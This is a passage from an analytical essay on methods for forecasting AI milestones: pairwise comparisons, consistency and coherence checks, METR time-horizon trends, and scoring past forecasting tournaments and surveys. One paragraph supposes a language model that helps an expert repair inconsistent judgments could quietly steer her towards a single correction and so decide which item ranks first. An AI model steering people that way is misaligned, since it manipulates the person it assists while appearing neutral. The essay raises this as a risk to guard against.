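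Their test supports the logarithmic formula but gives little reason to prefer comparisons over direct estimation. They had no true error rates to check against, so they could show only that different methods roughly agreed. They judged direct estimation slightly better overall because it was easier to use and gave better results, even though the experts felt more confident about their comparisons.

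AI milestones are also harder to estimate this way than operator errors. The nuclear analysts could put anchors at both ends of the scale and interpolate values for the tasks in between. A future milestone will usually be more difficult than any that AI systems have already reached, so the analyst has to extrapolate beyond the last anchor.

Because a unanimous vote would put two items infinitely far apart on Thurstone's scale, Comer and colleagues substitute a share slightly below 100%. The distance then depends on the size of the panel. It is about 2.0 units for a unanimous panel of 20 and about 1.4 for a unanimous panel of five. Comer and colleagues advise comparing only items that are fairly similar, which for AI would mean not comparing next year's coding benchmark with the automation of surgery.

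### Comparing a milestone with tasks of known length

Where a measured trend exists, the expert can compare the milestone with a point on it. Suppose she judges that the coding milestone would take a skilled person a little over ten times as long as a 16-hour task. That is about 167 hours, or roughly a month of work. Because the comparison is in hours, it avoids the ambiguity of "ten times as important".

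If the best systems now have a horizon of 16 hours, the milestone is log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings away. The wait depends on how long each doubling takes. In the January 2026 figures from METR (2026), the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days. Kokotajlo uses 4 months, and METR's original study found 7 months. The table shows the wait in months for each doubling time, and how it changes if the expert's estimate of the required horizon is three times too high or too low.

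| Required horizon | Doubling in 89 days | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 hours | 5.3 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| 167 hours | 9.9 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| 501 hours | 14.5 | 19.9 | 34.8 |

The best argument for combining paired judgments with a trend is that the logarithm turns a large error in the ratio into a moderate error in the date, as long as progress stays exponential. A threefold error in the ratio shifts the date by 1.6 doublings, which is between 5 and 11 months. Comparing the milestone with several tasks also tests the expert's consistency. If she puts it at 20 times an 8-hour task but 5 times a 40-hour task, her answers imply 160 and 200 hours, which changes the date by only about six weeks at a doubling time of 4 months.

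The expert must also say how reliable the system has to be. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. These horizons differ by a factor of about ten, or 3.4 doublings, which equals the whole distance to the milestone in the example. If an expert says "a month of work" without naming a success rate, the forecast is therefore ambiguous by more than a year.

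### Where the measurements stop

The 16-hour starting point is also uncertain. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also leaves some models unmeasured because it lacks the capacity. According to Metavert, as of 6 October 2026 the last logged update to METR's data was from 8 May. If the horizon was 16 hours in May and has doubled every 4 months since, it is now about 38 hours, more than one doubling closer to the milestone.

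Even below that limit, the results depend on which tasks METR includes. When it moved to a larger set in January 2026, the estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. No AI system had changed, but the shorter doubling time alone reduces the wait in the example from 18 months to under 15.

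The trend could also slow down or speed up. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that both the time horizon and the computing power used for training grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Their model assumes that better software alone cannot drive AI progress, and it makes the horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute. They doubt that compute can keep growing at its present rate through 2030. If its growth rate halved, a doubling time of 4 months would become 8, and the wait in the example would rise from 13.5 months to 27. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development would instead expect the horizon to grow faster than the current trend.

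Experts who name a date directly face the same uncertainty about the future pace of progress, so that uncertainty is no reason to prefer their dates. Using the trend at least requires experts to state their assumptions about that pace. But past data can't show whether the trend will speed up or slow down, and for distant milestones the judgment about future pace may matter more than everything METR has measured.

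Kwa's simpler model leaves out the time horizon. It has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and its median forecast is that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in 2032. He describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around. For example, his range for how much effective compute must grow for the automated share of research to rise from 50% to 73% is about 4.5-fold to 67-fold.

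Paired comparisons might narrow that range. Experts could compare research tasks by how hard they are to automate. Tasks that AI has already automated at known levels of compute could serve as anchor items.

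## Does consistency make an estimate more accurate?

Saaty and his followers trust an expert's weights only when inconsistency is low. Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, give the usual reason, which is that weights calculated from a person's judgments are unreliable if too many of those judgments are circular. Critics reply that an expert can be consistently wrong. Psychologists who study judgment distinguish consistency from accuracy. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call agreement with logic and the laws of probability "coherence" and agreement with the facts "correspondence".

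### A perfect score for a wrong theory

In one of the first tests of AHP, Thomas Saaty had his children, aged five and seven, compare the brightness of four identical chairs standing 9, 15, 21 and 28 yards from a light. Rozann Saaty checks their answers against the inverse square law, under which a chair twice as far away gets a quarter of the light.

Another judge might wrongly think that a chair twice as far away gets half the light. The table shows how many times brighter she would call the chair in each row than the chair in each column.

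| Chair | 9 yards | 15 yards | 21 yards | 28 yards | Her weight | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 yards | 1 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 3.11 | 0.426 | 0.607 |
| 15 yards | 0.60 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.87 | 0.255 | 0.219 |
| 21 yards | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.182 | 0.112 |
| 28 yards | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.137 | 0.063 |

Apart from rounding, her answers fit together perfectly, so her consistency ratio is zero. Yet she gives the farthest chair more than twice its true share. The children had a consistency ratio of 0.14, above the usual limit of 0.10, so a strict analyst would have asked them to revise their answers. Their weights of 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.05 were much closer to the truth.

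The check misses the imaginary judge's error because she makes the same mistake in every comparison. An AI expert could do this too. If she assumes that a milestone's difficulty depends only on the computing power it needs, and works out every ratio from that, she will look more reliable than a colleague who judges each pair separately.

An expert can get a consistency ratio of zero even more easily by naming a date for each milestone. The dates imply how many times as far away one milestone is as another, and these ratios are always consistent with each other. If perfect consistency were evidence of accuracy, it would count in favour of the direct estimates that AHP is supposed to improve on.

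### Comparing weights with known quantities

Supporters of AHP have better evidence than consistency, because they have also compared its weights with quantities that people can measure. Rozann Saaty scores these comparisons with a "compatibility index". If w is an item's estimated share and x its true share, the index is

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ/xᵢ)(xⱼ/wⱼ)

The analyst divides each estimate by the true value, then multiplies the average of these ratios by the average of their reciprocals. Perfect estimates score 1, and worse ones score higher. The children scored 1.015. Their mother, who judged the chairs separately and had a consistency ratio of 0.03, scored 1.003. The judge with the wrong theory would score 1.19.

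The index can make large errors look small. If an estimator gets three of four items right relative to each other but estimates the fourth at twice its true size, the index is only 1.09. For milestones, an error that large would mean estimating four years for a milestone that is two years away.

Most published scores are good. People who compared the areas of five shapes on a page scored 1.003, and a person who lifted objects two at a time to compare their weights scored 1.005. An audience of about 30 people agreed on estimates of how much of seven beverages Americans drink and scored 1.055, although they gave wine nearly twice its true share. In 1973, Thomas Saaty and a colleague compared the wealth of seven countries from general knowledge while on a flight. They scored 1.08, and their largest error was giving China half its true share.

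The network version has its own tests, mostly on market shares. Creative Decisions Foundation's *Comparing ANP Market Share Results to Actual Values* lists eight. For three clothing retailers (American Eagle, Abercrombie and Fitch, and Pacific Sunwear), the actual shares were 40.1%, 39.9% and 20.0%, and the network's estimates were 40.3%, 36.8% and 22.9%, which gives an index of 1.008.

A score like this means little until we know what someone could get without the method, so the table adds two simple guesses. The first gives every item an equal share. The second keeps the network's ranking of the items but ignores the amounts, and divides the market in the proportions 3:2:1 or 4:3:2:1.

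| Market | ANP | Equal shares | ANP's ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing retailers | 1.008 | 1.111 | 1.036 |
| Toy retailers | 1.008 | 1.213 | 1.061 |
| Hotel chains | 1.016 | 1.083 | 1.074 |
| Internet access in South Korea | 1.021 | 1.107 | 1.018 |
| Soft drinks | 1.023 | 1.203 | 1.001 |
| Car rental | 1.023 | 1.220 | 1.128 |
| Pizza chains | 1.054 | 1.548 | 1.233 |
| Household vehicles | 1.162 | 1.809 | 1.344 |

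ANP beats equal shares in all eight markets and its own bare ranking in six, which suggests that people's judgments of "how many times more" usually contained information that a ranking would have lost. The equal-shares column also shows that some markets are easier to estimate than others. The hotel estimate has a better index than the pizza estimate, but hotel shares are so even that a guess of 25% each does fairly well.

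### How much the validations prove

We don't know how many attempts failed, because neither Rozann Saaty nor the foundation reports how many they left out. Saaty, who collected only known successes, says that people have repeated the market-share exercise "over and over" in many industries. The foundation's list does include at least one weak result, the vehicle estimate, which gave trucks 21.5% instead of 10.2%.

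At least one analysis also changed after the answer was known. Electrical engineering students compared the electricity use of seven household appliances, and their estimates scored 1.455 on the index because they gave the radio five times its true share. Rozann Saaty then removed the radio, and the index fell to 1.024. Her reason was principled, since Thomas Saaty's scale is meant for items that differ by no more than a factor of nine. But a forecaster can't remove a milestone after learning she misjudged it.

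The judges usually had no data in front of them. Many of the business students built their models in class in about an hour and looked up the true shares afterwards. However, they had been seeing the shops and advertisements for years, so they already had a rough idea of the present fact they were estimating. Nobody has any such experience of when a future milestone will arrive.

A few of the validations were real forecasts. Ten grandmasters answered questionnaires for the 1978 world chess championship, and the hierarchy built from their answers gave a forecast that Anatoly Karpov would beat Viktor Korchnoi by six games to five. A notary recorded the forecast before the match, and it was exactly right. The design was excellent, but it tested only one match. Because the title went to the first player to win six games, the forecast had to get only the winner and the loser's score right.

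Another study gave two estimates of the number of children in rural Indian families, 5.6 and 6.5. Rozann Saaty compares them with 6.8 births per woman in 1972 and 5.6 in 1978. With two estimates and two true values to choose from, a close match isn't very surprising. One of the two forecasts of American recoveries that we can check was more than a year late.

von Solms (2011), in *Validity of the AHP/ANP*, doubts that the successes carry over to harder settings. He draws on research about groups. When somebody can demonstrate the right answer during the discussion, the group tends to accept it. When nobody can, the majority tends to win, or the most powerful members do if status varies a lot. He adds that the people in the published validations had no conflicting interests to defend.

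A panel on AI milestones would have a harder task, because nobody at the meeting can show which date is right and the members may include both employees and critics of AI companies. Analysts should therefore collect each person's judgments privately, instead of asking the panel to agree on a number as the drinks audience did.

Defenders also argue that AHP would not be so widely used if its results were useless. Its wide use is decent evidence that people find it helpful for making decisions, but they rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Von Solms proposes judging the method by criteria that matter to the people making the decision. That is sensible when a group has conflicting interests and there is no right answer, but a date forecast can be wrong even if the group is satisfied with it.

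### Ratios against direct estimates

Koczkodaj (1998) notes that nobody can prove mathematically that comparing pairs is better than estimating directly, so the question needs experiments. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons* (Por and Budescu, 2017) reports the most relevant ones, which tested both methods on probabilities. In the first study, people judged combinations of events, such as a sunny day on which the stock market rises. They estimated the probability of each combination directly, and also said which of two combinations was more likely and how many times more likely it was. Por and Budescu turned these ratios into probabilities with the geometric mean method described for AHP. In the second study, people first learned how often invented pairs of events occurred, then made both kinds of estimate.

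The ratio method was significantly more accurate in both studies. This is the best evidence for using it in forecasting, because the outcome was a probability that the researchers could check. "Significantly" here means that the difference was probably not due to chance, but it may have been small.

Part of the advantage may also come from the arithmetic. Probabilities calculated from ratios always add up to 1, while someone who estimates four combinations directly may give numbers that add up to 1.2. An analyst could correct that by dividing each number by 1.2, without asking for any comparisons.

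In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) collected direct probability judgments and ratio judgments, which compare events in pairs. The judgments covered both future events and events with known distributions. Making a person's probabilities coherent improved accuracy in every case. But people were about equally overconfident with either method, so pairwise comparison doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence, the most common fault of expert forecasts.

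*An empirical study of equivalence judgments vs. ratio judgments in decision analysis* (2001), an experiment on preferences, found that ratio judgments did worse than equivalence judgments, in which people say when two things would be worth the same to them. For milestones, this would mean asking experts for the year by which one event is as likely to happen as another is by 2030. As far as the published literature shows, nobody has tried this for AI.

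### Are coherent people more accurate?

The laws of probability offer a check similar to the consistency ratio. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed an experiment in which 58 psychology students rated how likely various statements were to be true. For example, the students gave a probability that the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one of the two. The first two numbers should add up to the third.

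Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.6 that Armstrong was the first person on the Moon, 0.3 that Aldrin was, and 0.7 that it was one of the two. The third answer should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.9. The analyst removes the conflict with the smallest possible change, which gives about 0.53, 0.23 and 0.77. Researchers call this "coherentization". The correct answers are 1, 0 and 1, so the total squared error falls from 0.340 to 0.327. It would fall by the same 0.013 if the first person had been Aldrin or somebody else. The correct answers are always coherent, so moving to the nearest coherent set brings the student's answers as a whole closer to them.

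The guarantee is weak. It covers the three answers together, so a single answer can still get worse. Here the probability for Armstrong, the correct answer, falls from 0.60 to 0.53. The improvement also can't be larger than the incoherence the analyst removes, so answers that are wrong but coherent don't change.

Collins and colleagues then gave more weight to the students whose original answers were more coherent. In the best case, this reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with weighting everyone equally. That figure comes from simulated groups of 100, drawn repeatedly from the same few students, and a formula that put nearly all the weight on the most coherent people. Even the strictest weighting sometimes increased the error, because a student who is certain of a wrong answer can still be perfectly coherent.

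Coherence was also a better guide to accuracy when statements about the same topic were spaced apart. Thirty students rated one statement from each of the 60 topics before returning to the first topic, while the other 28 rated all the statements about a topic in a row. Someone who knows the answer will give compatible probabilities an hour later, but someone who is guessing has probably forgotten her earlier guess. When the statements come in a row, she can make her probabilities add up without knowing the answer.

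In AHP, the analyst usually shows an expert her consistency ratio and invites her to improve it, which makes consistency easy to achieve and so less informative. Consistency would be more informative if the analyst mixed the comparisons with other questions, spread them over several sessions, and recorded the ratio before the expert revised any answers.

Coherence on one topic was a poor guide to accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, accuracy improved only slightly, and hardly at all among those who had rated the statements in a row. Fan and colleagues found that the weights helped more on the questions used to set them than on unrelated ones. An expert's consistency about next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that her dates for milestones in the 2040s are accurate.

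Coherence probably reflects some general skill. Small studies from the 1980s and 1990s found no reliable link between coherence and accuracy, but Collins and colleagues argue that these studies had too few participants and measured the two in incompatible ways. Superforecasters are more coherent than other forecasters. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) cite recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. They have also developed a questionnaire that measures how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. The questionnaire could help to select a panel before any milestone has resolved.

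### Consistency checks on language models

Language models are useful for studying this question because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions without fatigue affecting the answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten logical checks to forecasts by eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. One check tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Another tests whether the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of a second event if the first happens, equals the probability of both.

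They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. They set the threshold for failing a check at a profit of about one cent in a market with a one-dollar subsidy, which is what the trader would make if a model gave 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. They then compared the violations with Brier scores on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all of which resolved between May and August 2024.

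More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, but other checks were not very informative. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%. Including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

This correlation is across different models, and a more capable model is likely to be better at both logic and forecasting, so it doesn't show that making a given model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also tested this, by building a system that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its forecasts until they agree. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the system used, but not on other checks, and they did not become more accurate.

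This fits the moon example. An adjustment can slightly improve a set of answers overall while making the one that matters worse. The answers to the related questions may also be less accurate than the answer to the original question, in which case the adjustment spreads their errors to it.

The models are two years old and the questions resolved within a few months, so the results may not apply to current models or distant milestones. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, which should show whether consistency still correlates with accuracy for forecasts made several years ahead.

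### Repairing an expert's judgments

In AHP, calculating the weights already removes the contradictions. In the earlier example about compute, algorithms and environments, the expert's ratios of 2, 3 and 4 were not quite consistent, but her final weights imply consistent ratios of about 1.7, 2.6 and 4.6. If true ratios exist, the implied ratios are closer to them overall than her original answers were, when errors are measured on a logarithmic scale. As with probabilities, this is because the true ratios are consistent and the geometric mean gives the consistent set nearest to her answers.

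Using software to repair the table before the calculation can therefore improve the estimate only slightly, and it can do harm if the software changes the answers more than necessary to pass the test. *Improving AHP Consistency Through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak, 2025) describes an algorithm that pushes the consistency ratio below 0.0001. After such a repair, the ratio measures how well the software works and gives no information about the expert.

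*Are inconsistent decisions better?* (Linares, 2009) reports an experiment in which 18 graduate students ranked cars and an algorithm then removed the inconsistencies in their judgments. Most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences any better. This is evidence about satisfaction rather than accuracy, because preferences about cars have no correct answer.

For one task in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction*, which had correct answers, Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014) had 31 people compare the distances of five British cities from Portsmouth. They then produced three rankings for each person, based on the original answers, answers that software had adjusted to be more consistent, and answers that the person had reconsidered, starting with the most inconsistent. The original ranking was closest to the real distances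 for 20 people, the reconsidered one for 9 and the software's for 2.

Antoniades and Ishizaka conclude that reconsidering isn't worth the effort. But 13 of the 31 people changed nothing in this task, so their original and reconsidered rankings were identical. If those ties were all counted for the original ranking, it was closest for 7 of the remaining 18 people, compared with 9 for the reconsidered ranking. The experiment is too small to show whether rethinking helps, though the results do look bad for the software.

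An expert who rethinks her answers can add information that an algorithm lacks, because she may notice that she misread a question or meant a different kind of importance. But she may also change a number just to satisfy the analyst, and the consistency ratio looks the same either way. A simulation study by Sato and Tan, summarised by Maceika and colleagues, found no significant relationship between the consistency ratio and two measures of decision quality. This finding does not rule out a relationship, but it gives no support to the idea that a lower ratio means a better result.

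Maceika and colleagues propose that a language model explain each contradiction in plain language and let the expert correct it. This seems better than changing her answers without telling her, especially when she has misunderstood the question. But the model could steer her towards a particular correction. In the circular example, three corrections worked equally well, and each put a different driver first. A model that suggested just one of them could determine which driver ranks first while appearing only to help. It should show all three, and the analyst should keep the original answers so that others can see what changed.

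### A test on AI milestones

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment on milestones that will probably arrive within about three years. They would choose ten, each with an exact test, and randomly assign experts to one of three groups:

- The first group names a date for each milestone.
- The second group says how many times as long the wait for one milestone is as the wait for another. The pairs come in random order over several sessions, and nobody sees a consistency ratio.
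- The third group answers the same questions as the second, then sees its contradictions and may revise.

Everyone in the second and third groups would also name a date for the same milestone, so that the analyst can convert ratios into dates. She would run repair software on a copy of the second group's answers. When both milestones in a pair have arrived, she can compare the actual ratio of the waits with the ratio each expert gave or implied. If only one has arrived by the deadline, she can still score whether each expert predicted the right order.

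If low inconsistency is a sign of accuracy, the most consistent members of the second group should have the smallest errors. If rethinking helps, the third group should be more accurate than the second, by a larger margin than the software achieves. If comparing in pairs helps, the second group should be more accurate than the first. Every group should also have to be more accurate than two simple guesses: equal waits for all ten milestones, and dates extrapolated from measured trends.

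To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between consistency and accuracy, the researchers would need about 85 experts in the second group. Three groups of that size would total 255 experts, fewer than the 339 in the first waves of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. But all the experts would forecast the same ten events, so one surprising AI model could make everyone who shares a particular view look accurate. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment in a second field, such as robotics. They should publish the questions and the scoring rule before the first milestone is reached, and publish every result afterwards, including the failures.

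## How much calibration can be shown when few milestones have resolved

The best record of scored AI forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered 172 questions between June and October 2022, on topics from the price of hydrogen to human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

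The AI results on four of those questions surprised nearly everyone. Three were about the best scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about the year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

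| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. This is evidence that the experts understood AI better, but its strength depends on how closely the four outcomes are connected.

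### Four surprises or one?

If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply their probabilities. For the superforecasters,

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. For the experts, the product is about 1 in 500. The experts would then have made this set of results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters did, which is strong evidence in their favour.

If the outcomes are positively correlated, the chance that all four happen can be as high as the chance of the least likely one, but no higher. That upper limit is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, a ratio of less than 4 to 1.

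The second case is probably closer to the truth, because one unusually good model can raise the best scores on all the tests at once. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that results on five benchmarks in mathematics, coding, security and computer use are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability.

Milestones that share a cause can be much more likely to arrive together than independent ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough. With it, each of four milestones has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and without it, each has a 2% chance. Each milestone then has an overall chance of 9.8%. If the milestones were independent, all four would arrive on time about once in 11,000 cases. With the shared breakthrough, they all do so about once in 24, and in those cases a forecaster who gave each milestone exactly the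 right probability would look badly calibrated.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of questions. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four questions count as 1.6. Forty questions count as just under 2, and no number of questions would count as more.

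The figure of 1 in 32,000 would exaggerate the failure even if the outcomes were independent, because any particular set of results is unlikely, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives low probabilities to some things that happen. If we read each percentage in the table as the chance of a result at least that good, a calibrated forecaster would get a product as small as the superforecasters' about once in 130 sets of four questions, and one as small as the experts' about once in eight. The superforecasters' results are therefore some evidence of poor calibration, but the experts' results are hardly any.

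### Which questions get counted

Forecasters answered the Olympiad question with a year, so it could resolve by 2025 only if an AI system won gold early. If none had won by then, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit for expecting a later date.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and one of them arrives. Her forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but an analyst who looks only at the milestone that arrived will conclude that she underestimates AI. The fair method is to fix a date in advance and score all ten forecasts, including the 90% chance she gave each of the other nine milestones of not arriving.

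Without the Olympiad question, and treating the remaining questions as independent, the joint probability is about 1 in 740 for the superforecasters and 1 in 43 for the experts. The experts are still ahead, but much of their lead came from that one question, since the ratio between the two groups falls from 65 to 17 without it.

The choice of field also matters. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts may have expected faster technological progress in general, which would have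 made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups beat neither a rule that assumes no change nor one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

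### A better year for forecasters

A newer survey produced quite different results. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered questions from AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The table shows some of the results that Epoch AI reports.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
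| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, and one was too high. These five benchmarks alone give little reason to conclude that forecasters underestimate AI. But the two records aren't directly comparable. The 2025 forecasts covered about one year instead of two or three, and the AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

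The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Three of these questions resolved, all yes, and the median forecasts had been 60%, 65% and 30%. Two of the three were on the right side of 50%, but the Brier score across all three was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

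Neither record helps much in choosing between long-range views. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with opinions about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. This weakens the proposal to rely on the best short-range forecasters for distant milestones, though a modest relationship could easily go undetected with only 38 questions.

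### A forecast whose yardstick moved

The institute's expert panel has a forecast of METR's time horizon that resolves at the end of 2026. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, members predicted the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by then. The median predictions were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

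The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That horizon was already above the public's median. The experts' and superforecasters' medians implied a further rise of only 10 to 13% over almost eight months.

These forecasts look too low, perhaps because they follow an older trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is what METR's original study found. With the more recent doubling time of four months, 1.5 hours would grow to about 6.4 hours over the same period.

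However, METR has since changed the measure. Its November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the new tasks raised the estimate by 55%, as January's change did for GPT-5, 3.1 hours would become 4.8 without any improvement in AI, an increase much larger than the difference between the three groups' forecasts. The panel's question therefore needs to specify which set of tasks counts.

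The problem will probably get worse. In METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark tasks are misleading. He writes that on real tasks inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. So a forecast could be too low for METR's tasks but about right for ordinary work at an AI company.

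### Grading the survey milestones

The AI Impacts surveys offer a longer list of milestones. The writer Scott Alexander graded 32 of them in *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), using the forecasts from the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

The 2016 forecasts looked good. Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later. The researchers had expected AI to write a passable high school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year.

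The 2022 forecasts of the same milestones looked very poor. AI systems had reached nine of the milestones by June 2023, all before the median forecast. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so early. AI systems had reached three of the nine before the survey took place. For example, the median forecast for playing poker well enough to win the World Series was 2027, although an AI system had beaten a former champion in 2019.

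Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's forecast date shifted later by three years. If people tend to answer "about six years" whenever they are surveyed, their forecasts can look accurate in one round and badly wrong in the next without any change in their skill.

The nine surprises are also not independent of each other. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT satisfied five milestones, three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years, but because a single system satisfied them all, the misses are closer to one error than to five.

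### How to score an ordering

A pairwise method needs a score for relative judgments as well as one for dates. One simple score uses every pair of milestones in which AI systems have reached one but not the other. A forecast gets one point if it put the reached milestone earlier, half a point if it put both in the same year, and nothing if it put the reached milestone later. Random guessing earns half the points on average.

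The table applies this score to the forecasts and grades that Alexander published. For 2022, it leaves out the three milestones that AI systems had reached before the survey.

| Survey round | Pairs | Right | Wrong | Tied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 207 | 117 | 43 | 47 | 68% |
| 2022 | 138 | 65 | 41 | 32 | 59% |

The 2022 score is only slightly better than guessing, which agrees with Alexander's estimate of a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. The worst error was on Angry Birds, where the researchers expected AI to beat the best human players before it reached any other milestone on the list. As of June 2023, AI had still not done this.

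Even this modest result is uncertain. Alexander marks two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, as reached in his table for 2016 but as not reached in his table for 2022. The scores above treat them as not reached in both. If we count them as reached for 2016, that round's score falls from 68% to 62%. The 138 pairs for 2022 also involve only six reached milestones, so they contain far less information than 138 independent comparisons would. The grades are more than three years old, so someone should repeat the exercise.

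These researchers might have done better if they had compared the milestones in pairs, because many of the ties seem to come from round numbers. In 2022, the median forecast was exactly five years for 13 of the 23 unreached milestones. Direct comparisons would have made the respondents put them in order. Their score would have risen from 59% to 70% if they had broken every tie correctly, or fallen to 47% if they had broken every one wrongly.

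If experts give a probability that one milestone will come before another, analysts can use the Brier score instead. In either case, analysts should choose the pairs in advance, or they may favour comparisons that turned out to be easy or embarrassing.

### Right ratios and wrong dates

Suppose AI systems reach three milestones after 1, 2 and 4 years. One expert had forecast 2, 4 and 8 years. She got the order and the ratios right, but each of her forecasts is twice the actual wait. Another expert had forecast 1, 4 and 2 years. His forecast is too high by a factor of two for the second milestone and too low by a factor of two for the third, so his average error is zero, but he has those two milestones in the wrong order.

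To separate these errors, an analyst can divide each forecast wait by the actual one. The first expert's results are 2, 2 and 2, and the second's are 1, 2 and 0.5. The geometric mean (2 for her, 1 for him) shows how far the whole scale is off, which a bad anchor item can cause. The spread around that mean shows how far the ratios between milestones are off. Her ratios would be very useful with a better anchor, but changing the anchor would not fix his.

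All nine dates in the 2022 survey were too late, and their order was poor. A better anchor would have moved the dates closer to the present, but it couldn't have helped predict that language models would write essays before a machine won at Angry Birds.

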